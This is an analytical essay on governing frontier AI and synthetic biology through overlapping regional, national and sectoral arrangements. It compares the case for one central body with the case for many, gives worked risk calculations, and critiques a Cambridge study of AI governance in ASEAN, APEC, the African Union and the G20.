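# Governing frontier technology through many regional and sectoral arrangements

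## What it means to govern technology through many arrangements

Frontier technology is technology near the limit of what is now possible, whose risks nobody yet understands well. Examples include today's most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, and synthetic biology, the design and construction of genetic material. No single body governs either. Regional organisations, national and state legislatures, sector regulators and groups of allied states each make some of the rules, and scholars disagree about whether these rules together can provide adequate protection.

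A large company that builds a frontier model in California is subject to the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The act has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). The statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

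Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) found no federal law or regulation that applied to large language models as of October 2025 (*Aiming for AI Interoperability*). Presidents have instead made policy by executive order, and President Trump revoked President Biden's in January 2025. In September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies met Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation, while California's governor was deciding which of the legislature's new AI bills to sign (Mondaq, *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, 2026). *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists California's laws among the targets of a Justice Department task force on AI litigation.

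Once the company sells its model in the European Union, the EU's AI Act also applies, a binding law that imposes heavier duties on riskier uses. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) offers guidance instead. It published a guide to AI governance and ethics in 2024 and extended it to generative AI in 2025, but neither document overrides any member's national law, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). When a hospital back in California uses the model to answer patients' questions, a health-care rule unrelated to computing power bars the provider from using words that imply the software holds a medical licence. If the same, unchanged model also helps diagnose disease, it may count as a medical device and fall under yet another regulator.

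### Territory, use and alignment

SB 53, the AI Act and the ASEAN guide are regional arrangements because each covers a place, whether one state or most of a continent. The hospital rule is sectoral. It applies to a particular use of AI, and would cover a small, cheap model as readily as a frontier one. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (2026) observes that even within one country, health, farm, financial and language data often need separate institutions and ways of managing risk.

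States form groups based on political alignment. The G7's members are rich democracies on three continents, linked more by outlook than by location. In 2023, the G7 issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which each jurisdiction can carry out in its own way.

Arrangements also differ in whether they are binding. Binding law creates duties that a court or regulator can enforce, while voluntary guidance relies on reputation and self-interest. Most recent government frameworks on AI are voluntary. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and jurisdictions and counted 197 AI-related frameworks approved between November 2023 and September 2025, of which 150 were strategies, guidelines, white papers and other non-binding texts. The index found evidence of implementation for only 66 percent of existing frameworks in the Global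 North and 45 percent in the Global South.

Governance arrangements can combine binding and voluntary elements. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, describes governance instruments as a stack, with declarations of shared values at the top, legislation in the middle and detailed technical standards at the bottom. Industry standards are usually voluntary until a law refers to them. Under SB 53, a developer writes its own safety framework and picks its own danger thresholds, but must then comply with what it wrote. A newer California law, SB 813, sets up government-credentialed auditors, but no AI company has to hire one, as Moses notes.

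### Overlap without a hierarchy

Fragmentation occurs when several bodies make rules for the same matter without a common authority. Although the word sounds negative, this definition leaves open whether fragmentation does harm, which has to be settled by evidence. Fragmentation can occur within one country. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes frontier AI laws enacted by California, New York and Illinois, all covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Congress can set one rule for all three states, but until it does, a developer may have to comply with each state's law.

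Countries have no common legislature above them, and an issue that crosses borders may be governed by several institutions at once. Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one issue with no hierarchy among them. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) introduced the term and applied it to seeds and plant genes. For most of history, anyone could take a seed or a cutting, and nobody owned the genes inside. Then breeding, and later biotechnology, made those genes valuable. Seed and drug companies wanted patents on the varieties and medicines they developed, and countries rich in wild plants wanted control over the raw material.

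Rules on the matter accumulated in at least five places: a convention on plant breeders' rights, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, a network of crop research centres with its own gene banks, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, and the Convention on Biological Diversity. They had different participants and timetables, and a decision in one did not automatically override the others.

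Raustiala and Victor used the case to explore how such a complex develops. Existing rules always constrain new ones. Governments take an issue to whichever forum suits them best, which is known as forum shopping. Contradictions tend to arise where agreements meet, at what Raustiala and Victor call the "joints", and diplomats handle them with vague wording or with clauses that mark where one agreement stops and the next begins. Countries often work out a solution later, as they put the rules into practice, and then copy what succeeded into the next round of treaties. In the plant case, a broad consensus in favour of property rights emerged by the late 1990s, but it took decades and some of the conflicts outlasted it. That pace is a concern for a technology that changes by the month.

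Klein and Patrick (2024) applied the concept to AI in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*. They expect several institutions, some open to every state and some restricted to like-minded states. One of their models is climate policy, with its treaties, scientific panel, funds and city networks. They treat cyberspace as a warning, since discord among the major powers there produced extreme fragmentation.

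Polycentric governance is governance by many centres of decision that act independently but take account of one another. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren introduced the concept in 1961 to describe public services in American metropolitan areas, where reformers saw the overlapping agencies as chaotic. Elinor Ostrom, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, spent much of her career testing whether the reformers were right. She studied commons, which are resources that many people use and can jointly ruin, such as groundwater basins, fisheries and forests. One of her first cases was a coastal groundwater basin in California, where overpumping was letting in seawater and private companies and public utilities had to work out a response among themselves.

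In the 1970s Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues compared police departments. They found no case in which a large centralised department outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. They also found that metropolitan areas did better when only a few producers ran radio communications and crime laboratories. The research shows that patrolling a street and running a laboratory suit different scales, so small is not always better, and someone has to check which scale suits each task.

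Institutions that ignore each other can still form a regime complex, but they cannot govern polycentrically, because polycentric governance requires each to adjust to the others. Some of this adjustment may already be possible in AI governance. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 have consequences for AI governance around the world. A foreign regulator that studies those choices and revises its own rules in response is adjusting as Ostrom's theory requires. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues more generally that overlapping centres of authority are resilient, because one can back up another, and that they make it possible to learn from varied approaches.

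### How different rules can fit together

Functional equivalence is the claim that two different rules achieve the same result. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) gives the example of algorithmic bias, which the EU tries to reduce through legal compliance and ASEAN through voluntary standards and notices to users. The documents clearly show that both aim at fairer systems, but evidence of outcomes is needed to establish that both produce them.

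California's SB 53 includes a procedure for accepting compliance with federal incident-reporting standards in place of the state's own. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and the state treats it as compliant to the extent that it does. If the developer falls short of the federal standard, it violates California's law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops meeting the test.

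California's acceptance of a federal rule is one-way recognition, since the state asks for nothing in return. Under mutual recognition, regulators agree to accept each other's approvals or audits in place of their own. For example, when two aviation authorities accept each other's safety certificates for aircraft parts, a manufacturer need not go through the whole examination twice.

Interoperability is a less demanding goal. It means that a developer can meet several sets of rules with largely the same evidence and procedures, though each regulator still makes its own decision. For example, a developer might run one set of safety tests and file the results with regulators in both Sacramento and Brussels. SB 53 helps a little by letting developers put the required disclosures in a system card, the technical document that many of them already publish with a new model. Faveri and colleagues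 call this regulatory interoperability to distinguish it from technical interoperability, which is the ability of computer systems to connect.

One reason they give for wanting it is to prevent "regulatory venue shopping", usually called regulatory arbitrage, in which companies or individuals move an activity to the place with the weakest rules. For instance, a customer who wants a dangerous DNA sequence could order it from a supplier in a country that does not require suppliers to screen what they make. This differs from forum shopping, in which governments choose where to negotiate.

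A common floor is a minimum requirement that all arrangements share. The World Trade Organization's intellectual property agreement, for example, sets minimum standards of protection for its members. Similarly, under a US federal regulation reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, California can get permission to set its own pollution standards for off-road engines if they are, "in the aggregate", at least as protective as the federal ones. This wording allows a looser standard on one point if the standards as a whole are still as protective. A common floor also limits arbitrage, but only among those who accept it.

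### Three questions that often run together

AI governance is plainly fragmented. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 950 governance documents. That count overstates the fragmentation, because many documents could agree with one another, so their content is better evidence. Adams and colleagues found that only two subjects were fairly consistent priorities across regions: safety and security, and transparency and explainability. Priorities differed by region on labour, the environment and most other matters.

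Klein and Patrick think some fragmentation is inevitable because the United States, the EU and China brought such different attitudes to governing the internet. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* advises companies to learn to navigate incompatible rules. For AI that states pursue for strategic power, *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) treats fragmentation as structural and beyond what better institutions could fix, but it allows that commercial AI may sustain cooperation that is fragmented but still works. None of this shows that the present amount of fragmentation is unavoidable. Plant genetics had at least five overlapping regimes, and one of them still set minimum standards.

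Harm is the hardest of the three to establish. METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, found wide differences between companies' safety protocols, with some omitting strong safeguards entirely. The World Economic Forum (2025) cites this research and concludes that a shared global approach is essential. But companies under a single government can differ just as widely if that government requires nothing of them. Moses points out that California has no substantive safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release. A single world authority could also fail to set one.

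Adams and colleagues think countries may reasonably differ, because they face different risks and have different capacities, but that fragmentation becomes a problem when it prevents a shared minimum of protection. They warn that "systems may become interoperable before protections do". Their index scores national governance and does not directly assess AI systems or the conduct of the companies that build them. It can show where protections are absent, but not whether fragmentation made people less safe. That would require a comparison with what a more unified arrangement would have done, like the one Ostrom's group made with the police.

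Two positions dominate the debate. Pragmatic pluralism holds that regional and sectoral arrangements should stay different because the places and uses they govern differ. Its supporters want the arrangements to work together on shared problems but see no need for identical rules.

Critics argue that fragmentation weakens coordination on safety, because dangerous activity can escape regulation in the gaps between arrangements. Where everyone's safety depends on the least protected participant, they want at least binding minimum standards for all, and some want a single institution to enforce them.

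## The arguments for one institution and for many

Governments had to choose between one institution and many long before AI. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws lessons for AI from those choices, mainly in trade, the environment and security.

Centralisation here means the degree to which a single global institution handles the coordination, oversight or regulation of an issue. Trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO). Environmental policy is much less centralised, with hundreds of treaties that often overlap.

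### What trade, the environment and security suggest

The main argument for a central body is its power over governments and rival institutions. The WTO's rules are so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade restrictions for fear of conflicting with them. People who wanted stronger environmental treaties may not see this influence as an advantage.

No institution has comparable authority over the environment. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, potent greenhouse gases that climate negotiators wanted to reduce. Governments took almost 30 years to agree on an amendment that resolved this conflict.

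A central body can also save money. It needs one secretariat, and delegates have fewer meetings to attend, which matters most to poor countries and civil society groups. Separate AI bodies would all have to hire from the same small pool of machine-learning experts.

One argument against centralisation is that broad agreements can take a long time to negotiate. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 percent. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a cut of 38 percent. Cihon and colleagues expect talks on AI to be especially slow, because a few states have far more at stake than the rest and companies know more about the technology than governments do.

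A central institution may be brittle once it exists. The features that make it stable also make it hard to change, as reformers of the International Labour Organization found in the 1990s. Lobbyists need to capture only one body. If the institution becomes ineffective but survives, it can prevent a better one from replacing it, whereas a regime complex fails completely only if all its parts fail at once. Still, powerful companies and states can afford to send people to every forum, so having many institutions does not reliably prevent capture. Good design can make a central institution less brittle, for example by having its mandate expire unless governments renew it.

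Stricter treaties also attract fewer states. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change settled for national pledges with few legal obligations, partly so that the US president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States joined and later withdrew. The states that lead in AI may be the most opposed to regulating it globally, so a strict treaty could lose the members it needs. Cihon and colleagues suggest that several smaller agreements might attract powerful states that would refuse a comprehensive one.

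They think the answer depends on design for two other matters, including forum shopping. Rich countries used it to shift negotiations on intellectual property from one UN body to another and finally to the WTO, over the protests of poorer countries. But campaigners against landmines used the same tactic when they left stalled talks on conventional weapons and helped to produce the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty.

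Whether one institution would coordinate policy better than many is also uncertain. A central body can prevent contradictory rules, but separate bodies sometimes coordinate by themselves, and a patchwork of trade treaties eventually came together in the WTO. That took decades, during which forum shopping and inaction were common.

Cihon and colleagues do not recommend either arrangement outright. They think a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They propose monitoring the existing institutions until the choice is clearer, to see whether their rules conflict, whether they take steps to complement each other, and whether they fill gaps in coverage.

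*Fragmentation and the Future*, the journal version of their paper, applies these trade-offs to high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. There are strong arguments on both sides. A powerful institution with good forecasters could act early, and forum shopping could waste time that governments do not have. But the technology might arrive before negotiations finish, and the risks might then change so quickly that the institution's mandate no longer covers them. Cihon and colleagues raise the option of centralising only a few linked, high-risk issues, or the supply of computing power, and leaving other uses of AI to other bodies.

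### Improving the institutions that exist

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, agree with critics of fragmentation that current arrangements are inadequate. They describe a "weak" regime complex in which institutions have some links but mostly work separately. Its agreements are often vague. Every member of the G20 group of large economies endorsed fairness in AI, for example, yet the EU restricts facial recognition while China permits systems that identify people's ethnicity. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but fewer than a quarter had worked with the agency on its policy tools by early 2023.

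They propose a stronger regime complex. Institutions would align their targets, share more information and set up ways to resolve conflicts, while governments would create new bodies mainly to fill gaps. An expert body would supply common goals. They suggest the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, as a stopgap, preferably with a mandate from the more representative G20.

The main advantage of this approach is that work can continue in one forum while another is deadlocked. Roberts and colleagues use climate policy as their precedent. After the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference failed, governments did more to encourage cities, companies and states to act within their own responsibilities, informed by a shared scientific panel. Roberts and colleagues concede that participants can break their promises, as some have on climate, and that states compete more fiercely in AI.

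Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, draws a bleaker lesson from the same case. Governments still struggle to act on climate change, even though it moves slowly and scientists largely agree about it, while AI moves fast and lacks such agreement. Both readings may be right, since decentralised climate policy may have achieved more than the failed treaty talks but still not enough.

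In *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Brookings Institution, 2025), Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues are more positive about the existing variety. They want a "network of networks", modelled on the internet, in which many forums build on each other's work. Some efforts would duplicate others, but Kerry and colleagues value this redundancy for its resilience and the chance to experiment, as *The Digital Gorilla* does.

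Their best example began in 2016, when Japan proposed that G7 ministers study AI. The OECD took over the project and in 2019 adopted principles that became the basis for a G20 declaration. The G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers took a similar route. Another 49 governments joined a group that supports it, and the OECD developed a system for companies to report how they are complying. Small groups of like-minded states can evidently move quickly, and larger bodies can then spread what they produce, but the spread of a text is weak evidence that developers have become more careful.

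The internet comparison has a drawback too. The internet sends data by whatever route is open, so one blocked line rarely stops a message. A regulatory network with the same flexibility would let a developer go around its strictest member. Kerry and colleagues acknowledge this danger and, like Faveri and colleagues, want interoperable rules to reduce it. They also note that engineers had to add much of the internet's security after building it.

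CFR, the American foreign-policy think tank, gives a different reason for accepting fragmentation. It argues that much of AI's effect on people will depend on how banks, drug laboratories, city governments and hospitals use it, and that these need rules that fit their work. The argument is persuasive for a bank's credit decisions. But CFR explicitly limits it to the adoption of AI, not infrastructure such as chips and data centres, so it offers little guidance on whether a developer should train a dangerous model.

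### The case for an atomic agency for AI

The best-known model for a central body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear standards and inspects countries for compliance. According to Kerry and colleagues, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever are among those who have called for a similar body for the most advanced AI.

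The argument for a single international institution rests largely on verification. A state that slows development for safety needs to know that its rivals are doing the same, and a declaration of principles doesn't show whether they are. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists the lack of effective verification among the main reasons commitments on AI are hard to enforce. International inspectors could give each side evidence about the other even if neither trusted the other's regulators.

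For example, under the proposal on the website Keep the Future Human, an international agency would agree with its member states on limits to the computing power that developers may use, and those limits would have legal force in each member's territory. The agency could lower the limits if better algorithms made a given amount of computing more dangerous, or raise them if developers could show that their systems were safe enough. Large systems below the limit would still have to meet international standards.

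Roberts and colleagues doubt that the nuclear model suits AI. Nuclear programmes depend on scarce physical materials, while AI, they argue, has no similar bottleneck. People also disagree about what counts as AI and which harms matter. An agency responsible for all AI would need unprecedented powers, including access to private companies' work, and those companies would have strong commercial reasons to try to capture the agency.

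This objection is weaker for frontier models than for AI as a whole. Chesterman observes that a few firms in a few jurisdictions control the computing power, cloud services and model development on which frontier AI depends. American export controls on advanced chips show that a government can restrict access to some of these resources. An agency that supervised only the largest training runs would therefore need much narrower powers than the one Roberts and colleagues reject. But it would have to keep revising its thresholds as developers learned to do more with less computing power.

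Timing is a harder problem because, if AI follows the usual pattern, governments may create the agency only after the catastrophe it should have prevented. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, twelve years after the bombing of Hiroshima, and Roberts and colleagues note that it gained substantive powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty was concluded in 1968. Chesterman argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, and points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars. He gives the Montreal Protocol as an example of swifter action.

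The World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, proposes a more gradual route. A platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly would first coordinate existing bodies and set standards. It would also have some authority to oversee how states implement them, and international conventions could gradually make compliance compulsory. The conference's report borrows inspection from the IAEA, scientific assessment from the UN's climate panel, binding dispute settlement from the WTO and emergency response from the World Health Organization. In an extreme case, countries would jointly suspend risky experiments or halt a model's deployment.

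Such a platform would have the broad membership that the G7 lacks, but it would face the trade-off between wide participation and demanding rules. Kerry and colleagues report that in 2024 the General Assembly declined to back a proposal for the UN Secretariat to manage a fund for building AI capacity. States that would not trust the UN to manage such a fund seem unlikely to let it stop their most valuable AI projects.

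Some people who fear fragmentation have given up on a central regulator. In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala compares AI developers to merchants who avoided a king's tax by landing their cargo a few miles along the coast. Such arbitrage can give companies that avoid safety rules a competitive advantage. Marwala adds that large companies can afford lawyers for dozens of regulatory systems but small ones cannot, so fragmentation may strengthen the firms that already dominate.

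He nevertheless considers a single global regulator unlikely, because governments see AI as too important to national power. He proposes instead that governments agree on core safety standards and recognise each other's certificates. To enter a market, developers would need "governance passports", which are auditable records of how they trained, tested and monitored their models. These measures could discourage arbitrage if the large markets all insisted on them, but their effectiveness would then depend on how good the certificates were.

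### Commercial and strategic AI

Different kinds of AI may need different answers. *High vs. Low AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work) separates commercial systems from those that states develop for military and intelligence purposes. The author, Antonio Max, thinks regime complexes suit commercial systems. Standards bodies, regulators and company ethics boards overlap, but they broadly agree about transparency and accountability, and their staff meet to work on specific technical problems.

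Strategic AI lacks these conditions. NATO and the Chinese military want incompatible outcomes and keep their capabilities secret, so they are not trying to solve a shared problem through separate institutions. Max therefore doubts that even international control of computing power could work, though he expects cooperation on commercial AI to continue alongside the rivalry.

His main precedent is the relationship between the EU and Russia after 2014, when trade in energy survived a severe political crisis. The choice is unfortunate, because Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the EU has since cut its imports of Russian gas by more than half. Strategic conflict can evidently destroy commercial cooperation, even when both sides have a lot of money at stake.

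Commercial and military AI are also hard to separate. Chesterman cites the public dispute in 2026 between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over whether the military could use Claude for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. Because Claude is a general-purpose commercial product, a regime limited to commercial AI would cover its use by businesses but not by the military.

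More broadly, Chesterman complains that debates about institutional design neglect who has power. Companies decide what to build, how fast to build it and when to release it. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members committed to laws on digital technology that respect human rights, but only called on technology companies to respect those rights. States do have means of control, including export restrictions and access to their markets. Both a central agency and a network would have to rely on their members for these.

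### When the least protected participant sets the risk

The strongest reason for a common minimum standard comes from the economics of public goods, which benefit everyone, including people who did nothing to provide them. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a circular island on which each resident builds the stretch of sea wall beside their own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so its height determines how safe everyone is. Hirshleifer contrasted this "weakest-link" problem with goods for which everyone's contributions add up, and with "best-shot" goods, for which only the most successful effort counts.

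Scott Barrett, another economist, later applied similar distinctions to international cooperation. Eradicating smallpox required success in every country, because the disease could spread again from any country where it remained. Deflecting an asteroid would require only one capable country.

AI governance involves more than one kind of problem. If a laboratory discovers a reliable way to detect deception by AI models and publishes it, every developer can benefit, so the discovery is a best-shot good and needs no world authority. A biased hiring program mostly harms people where employers use it. A model that helped someone start a pandemic would endanger people everywhere, including in countries with excellent rules, so controlling such a model is much closer to a weakest-link problem.

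The weakest participant can have a large effect on the overall risk. Suppose four jurisdictions each have a 1 percent chance per year of a catastrophic AI failure and a fifth has a 10 percent chance. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five avoid one in a given year is 0.99⁴ × 0.90, or about 86.5 percent, which leaves about a 13.5 percent chance of at least one failure.

If the four strong jurisdictions all halve their risk, the joint chance falls to 11.8 percent. It falls further, to 8.7 percent, if only the weak one halves its risk. If a common floor brought the weak jurisdiction's risk down to 1 percent, the same as the others, the joint chance would be 4.9 percent.

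Regulatory arbitrage makes the imbalance worse. Suppose the four strong jurisdictions halve their risk by imposing stricter rules, and some developers respond by moving to the fifth. If this raises the fifth's risk from 10 to 12 percent, the joint chance is 13.7 percent, slightly higher than before the reform.

These figures assume that failures are independent and do equal harm. Failures could cluster, however, if developers in several countries use the same flawed method. The joint chance would then be lower than 13.5 percent, but improvements in the strong jurisdictions could also achieve less, because some of their failures would coincide with one in the weak jurisdiction.

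The assumption of equal harm matters even more. Few countries can currently build frontier models, and a country with lax rules may have only small developers. In the example, if a failure in the weak jurisdiction does less than two-fifths as much harm as a failure elsewhere, halving the risk in the four strong jurisdictions prevents more expected harm than improving the weak one. A regulator would need to know where the dangerous activity takes place before deciding which link is weakest.

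A weakest-link problem does not necessarily require a world regulator. Rich countries could pay for inspectors and training in the jurisdiction with the weakest rules, or refuse to buy from developers there until the rules improved. This would not work on a major power that wanted neither the help nor access to those countries' markets, and in that case the advocates of a binding agreement have the better argument.

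### When several regulators examine the same product

Overlap between regulators can protect people or let developers evade scrutiny, depending on how the regulators treat each other's decisions. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw and three regulators each have a 30 percent chance of missing it. If the model must pass all three reviews and the regulators work independently, the chance that all of them miss the flaw is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent.

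Now suppose that two of the reviewers accept the first one's finding. Only one of the three regulators then examines the model, so the flaw gets through 30 percent of the time. If all three examine the model but the developer needs only one approval, the flaw gets through 65.7 percent of the time, because only one reviewer has to miss it. And if the developer may choose its own reviewer and finds one that misses 80 percent of flaws, the flaw gets through 80 percent of the time.

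| How the reviews are connected | Chance that the flaw gets through |
|---|---|
| The model must pass three independent reviews | 2.7% |
| Two reviewers accept the first one's finding | 30% |
| The developer tries all three and needs one approval | 65.7% |
| The developer chooses a reviewer that misses 80% of flaws | 80% |

The first three arrangements have the same number of equally competent reviewers. The number of regulators matters less than how they are connected. The redundancy that Kerry and colleagues value protects people when a developer has to satisfy several regulators, but endangers them when the developer can choose the easiest one. The certificates that United Nations University wants countries to recognise would save developers a lot of repeated work, but would also replace several examinations with one.

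A single world reviewer that missed 30 percent of flaws would do no better than the second arrangement. To match three independent reviewers, it would have to miss fewer than 3 percent. Pooling the best experts and giving them full access to companies' models might make a world reviewer much better than any national one, but probably not eleven times better.

Assuming independence is again optimistic, since reviewers may share tests and blind spots. If one flaw in ten is undetectable by any existing test, and each reviewer still misses 30 percent of flaws overall, three reviews together would miss about 11 percent rather than 2.7 percent. A new kind of test could lower that figure, but adding more reviewers would hardly change it.

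The calculation also treats every missed flaw as equally harmful and ignores the harm done by rejecting safe products. If each reviewer wrongly rejects a safe model 10 percent of the time, a developer that needs all three approvals will be turned down 27 percent of the time. Governments might accept that rate of wrongful rejection for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but they probably should not accept it for software that schedules hospital appointments.

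## The Cambridge study of regional forums

The fullest case for pragmatic pluralism comes from a December 2025 study by Turobov and colleagues at the University of Cambridge's AI and Geopolitics Project. They examined what four international forums had written about AI over ten years and concluded that most of the world is building its own practical AI governance instead of choosing between American, Chinese and European models.

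Turobov and colleagues chose ASEAN, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), the African Union and the G20 because most research on AI governance concentrates on Western-led bodies. ASEAN takes decisions by consensus. APEC is a voluntary forum of 21 economies around the Pacific, and the African Union has 55 member states.

According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), the project aims to challenge the idea that AI is an arms race between the United States and China, partly because believing in such a race can help bring one about. Researchers promoting a view can still be right, but their method must be able to find disagreement as well as agreement.

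### How documents became themes

Turobov and colleagues collected 327 policy documents and press releases from 2015 to 2024. Of these, 99 came from the African Union, 85 from ASEAN, 72 from APEC and 71 from the G20. The researchers used a large language model to label passages in each document with short topic codes. They checked the model's quotations by hand and grouped the codes into broader themes, such as gender equality or data governance. They then drew a network linking each forum to the themes it mentioned at least eight times.

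The team had already tested this kind of coding on 63 UN documents. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2024) report in *Using ChatGPT for Thematic Analysis* that a customised version of ChatGPT produced more than 700 codes and made an error about once every 15 to 20 documents. It sometimes made up a quotation from its own summary of the text or chose a poor label, such as "AI Governance" for a passage about designing systems that people can understand.

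At the same rate, 327 documents would yield about 16 to 22 errors, too few to change the main results. Checking quotations by hand should catch the invented ones, but it can't reveal passages the model missed, so a forum might appear to have neglected a subject that its documents discuss. In the pilot, the researchers compared the model's codes with the output of topic modelling, a statistical method that groups words by how they occur together, but they acknowledge that the two don't correspond directly. Having someone code a sample of the documents without seeing the model's work would be a stricter check.

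The eight-mention threshold is low and easier to reach in a larger collection. Even if every mention came from a different document, eight mentions would cover only one in nine of APEC's documents and one in twelve of the African Union's.

At least one mistake also came from human interpretation. Turobov and colleagues cite seven Latin American countries with AI strategies as evidence of coordination within APEC, but only three of them, Chile, Mexico and Peru, are members. The passage they quote shows only that all seven countries had adopted strategies or were preparing them.

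### Ten shared themes

All four forums passed the threshold on ten themes: digital transformation, the digital economy, transformative AI, gender equality, policy development, education and skills, international cooperation, work and labour, climate and environmental policy, and AI strategy. Three of the four also passed it on regional cooperation, data governance, economic development, cybersecurity and AI ethics.

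Some of this agreement is informative. APEC's documents mention gender equality 21 times, even though APEC exists mainly to promote trade and could easily have ignored the subject. But about half of the ten themes are so broad that almost any international body writing about AI would mention them. Any set of 70 official documents on AI would almost certainly include something about policy development or digital transformation.

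A count of mentions measures only attention, and two forums can discuss the same subject while wanting opposite things. Data governance, for example, is a theme that three of the four forums share. Turobov and colleagues explain that two of the four want data to move freely and two want states to control it. Any three forums must therefore include both sides.

The forums are not independent of each other either. Indonesia belongs to ASEAN, APEC and the G20, and the African Union has been a member of the G20 since 2023. The G20 took its AI principles from the OECD. Turobov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, nevertheless argues that the forums reached similar priorities independently because they face similar problems, so their agreement should survive diplomatic quarrels. If the agreement came partly from shared members and borrowed texts, it may be less durable than he thinks.

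His essay extends the argument to 1,041 documents by adding 714 from the UN, the OECD, the WTO and NATO. In *Moving beyond competition*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2026) applied much the same method to those 714 and found that the four organisations' approaches complemented one another. Because the method finds common ground even between a military alliance and a trade body, it may mostly be detecting the vocabulary of official writing about AI. The researchers could test this by coding documents from governments with openly opposed policies and checking whether the themes reflect that opposition.

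AI risk is not among the ten. It passed the threshold in the African Union's documents, with 19 mentions, and in the G20's, with 14, but not in APEC's or ASEAN's. The African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) has minimising risks as one of its five focus areas. APEC and ASEAN may still have discussed danger, since the coding may have placed some warnings under ethics, security or regulation. ASEAN's secretary-general, for example, described the impact of AI, synthetic biology and quantum technology on security as profound. Still, critics of fragmentation doubt that many separate bodies can control a dangerous model, and agreement about jobs and education does little to address that concern.

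Turobov and colleagues describe the forums as a third path for a "global majority" with 62 percent of the world's GDP. *Beyond western paradigms* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2025) confirms that this figure is APEC's share alone. APEC includes the United States and China, which together produce more than 40 percent of world output, and its other 19 members produce roughly a fifth. The G20 also includes both countries and the EU, and several of the study's G20 quotations date from years when Japan or Italy held the presidency. A one-page summary that Turobov and colleagues posted in April 2026 keeps the phrase "global majority" but omits the GDP figure.

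### Different tools, same result?

Turobov and colleagues mainly argue that the forums are functionally equivalent, meaning that they agree on what AI governance has to achieve and differ only in how they pursue it. They compare the four forums on bias, transparency, data and capacity-building (giving people and institutions the skills and resources to govern AI).

| Forum | Bias | Transparency | Data | Capacity-building |
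|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEC | Trials of products and policies | Officials keep the final decision | Free flow with shared standards | One member helps another, as Korea helped Peru |
| ASEAN | Safeguards by organisations that use AI | Telling people when AI is involved | AI models for local languages and cultures | AI literacy for more than 5 million people |
| African Union | Closing gender, income and rural gaps | AI that fits African culture and aims | State control | A continental group of experts |
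| G20 | Training data from many languages and cultures | Common principles | Free flow | Simpler rules for small firms |

APEC's trials include regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. ASEAN and the G20 also favour such experiments. ASEAN's guide explains that an AI system may keep learning after its release, so a single test beforehand can become out of date. This shared support for trials is one of the study's more useful findings, because regulators could exchange results even if their laws differed.

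Turobov and colleagues first write that a sandbox and a safety audit are equivalent if both lead to a safer system. When they discuss bias, they drop this condition and state that "the safety outcome is the same", but they give no measurements of bias before or after any forum acted. The university's announcement, Bennett School of Public Policy's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025), presents equivalent safety outcomes as a finding of the study.

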